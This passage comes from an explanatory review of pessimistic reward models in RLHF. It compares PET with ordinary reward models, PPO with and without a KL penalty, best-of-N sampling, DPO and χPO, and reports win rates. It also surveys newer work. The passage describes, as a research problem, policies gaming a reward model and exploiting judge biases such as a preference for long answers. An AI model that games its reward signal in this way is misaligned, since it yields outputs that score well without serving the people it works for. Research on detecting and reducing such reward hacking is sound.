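A response that the comparisons clearly support keeps its high score, because lowering that score would make the predictions worse. PPO then trains a policy on the fixed reward model.

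PET's reward model works much like ATAC's critic. PET replaces the actor with best-of-N sampling, the recorded actions with the reference policy's responses, and the Bellman error with the error in predicting preferences. Xu and colleagues cite ATAC and ARMOR among the sources of their adversarial approach. However, ATAC trains its critic against the policy it returns, while PET trains its reward model without the PPO policy. PPO could therefore find responses that the reward model overrates but that best-of-64 would hardly ever produce.

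They tested this on Reddit summaries, with policies and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often each policy's summary was better than a human-written one:

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the policy trained on PET's reward model did not. This supports the claim that a pessimistic reward model can replace the KL penalty. It also shows that a policy can move very far from the reference policy and still do well. Adding a KL penalty to PET's reward lowered the win rate, which suggests that the two together were too cautious.

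But PET without a KL penalty scored only 0.6 points higher than the usual approach, PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, which reached 40.2%. In direct comparisons with six other methods, the judge preferred PET's summaries between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

PET helped best-of-N sampling more, though the gain shrank as N grew. It raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at N = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at N = 128.

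The same comparison included two of the other methods from the previous section. χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, won 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 34.0% for DPO with an added supervised loss. The theoretical advantage of the chi-squared penalty over KL was therefore hardly visible on this task, at least with the settings Xu and colleagues used.

The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the comparisons also scored the results, so the true reward was known, as in the gold-model experiments. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, 92.8 for χPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues used only about a quarter of the usual amount of data, which should favour methods that handle uncertainty well.

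### Newer methods, human judges and current practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies pessimism at other points in the process. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) changes best-of-N sampling to return the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies and uses the lowest reward they imply for each response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty to the policy's reward and relates it to the worst-case reward in a confidence set, assuming that the reward is linear in known features.

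*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. An average score of 3 could mean that everyone rates the response 3, or that half of people rate it 6 and half rate it 0. If the spread comes from real disagreement rather than a lack of knowledge, more labels won't reduce it, just as more data won't remove the part of MOPO's penalty that comes from real randomness.

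All the experiments above use a model as the judge for their main results, even when people supplied the original preferences. A policy can then improve its score by exploiting a bias that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism to reduce reward hacking in best-of-N sampling, but it relies on public benchmarks and collects no new data from people. Testing whether a pessimistic reward model helps by human standards would require people to compare the policies' responses at several levels of optimization.

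*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes the standard method in 2026 as training a single reward model and optimizing a policy against it with a KL penalty. This method limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't subtract an estimate of the reward model's error from the reward. The experiments don't show whether any major laboratory instead trains its released models on a lower bound for the reward.
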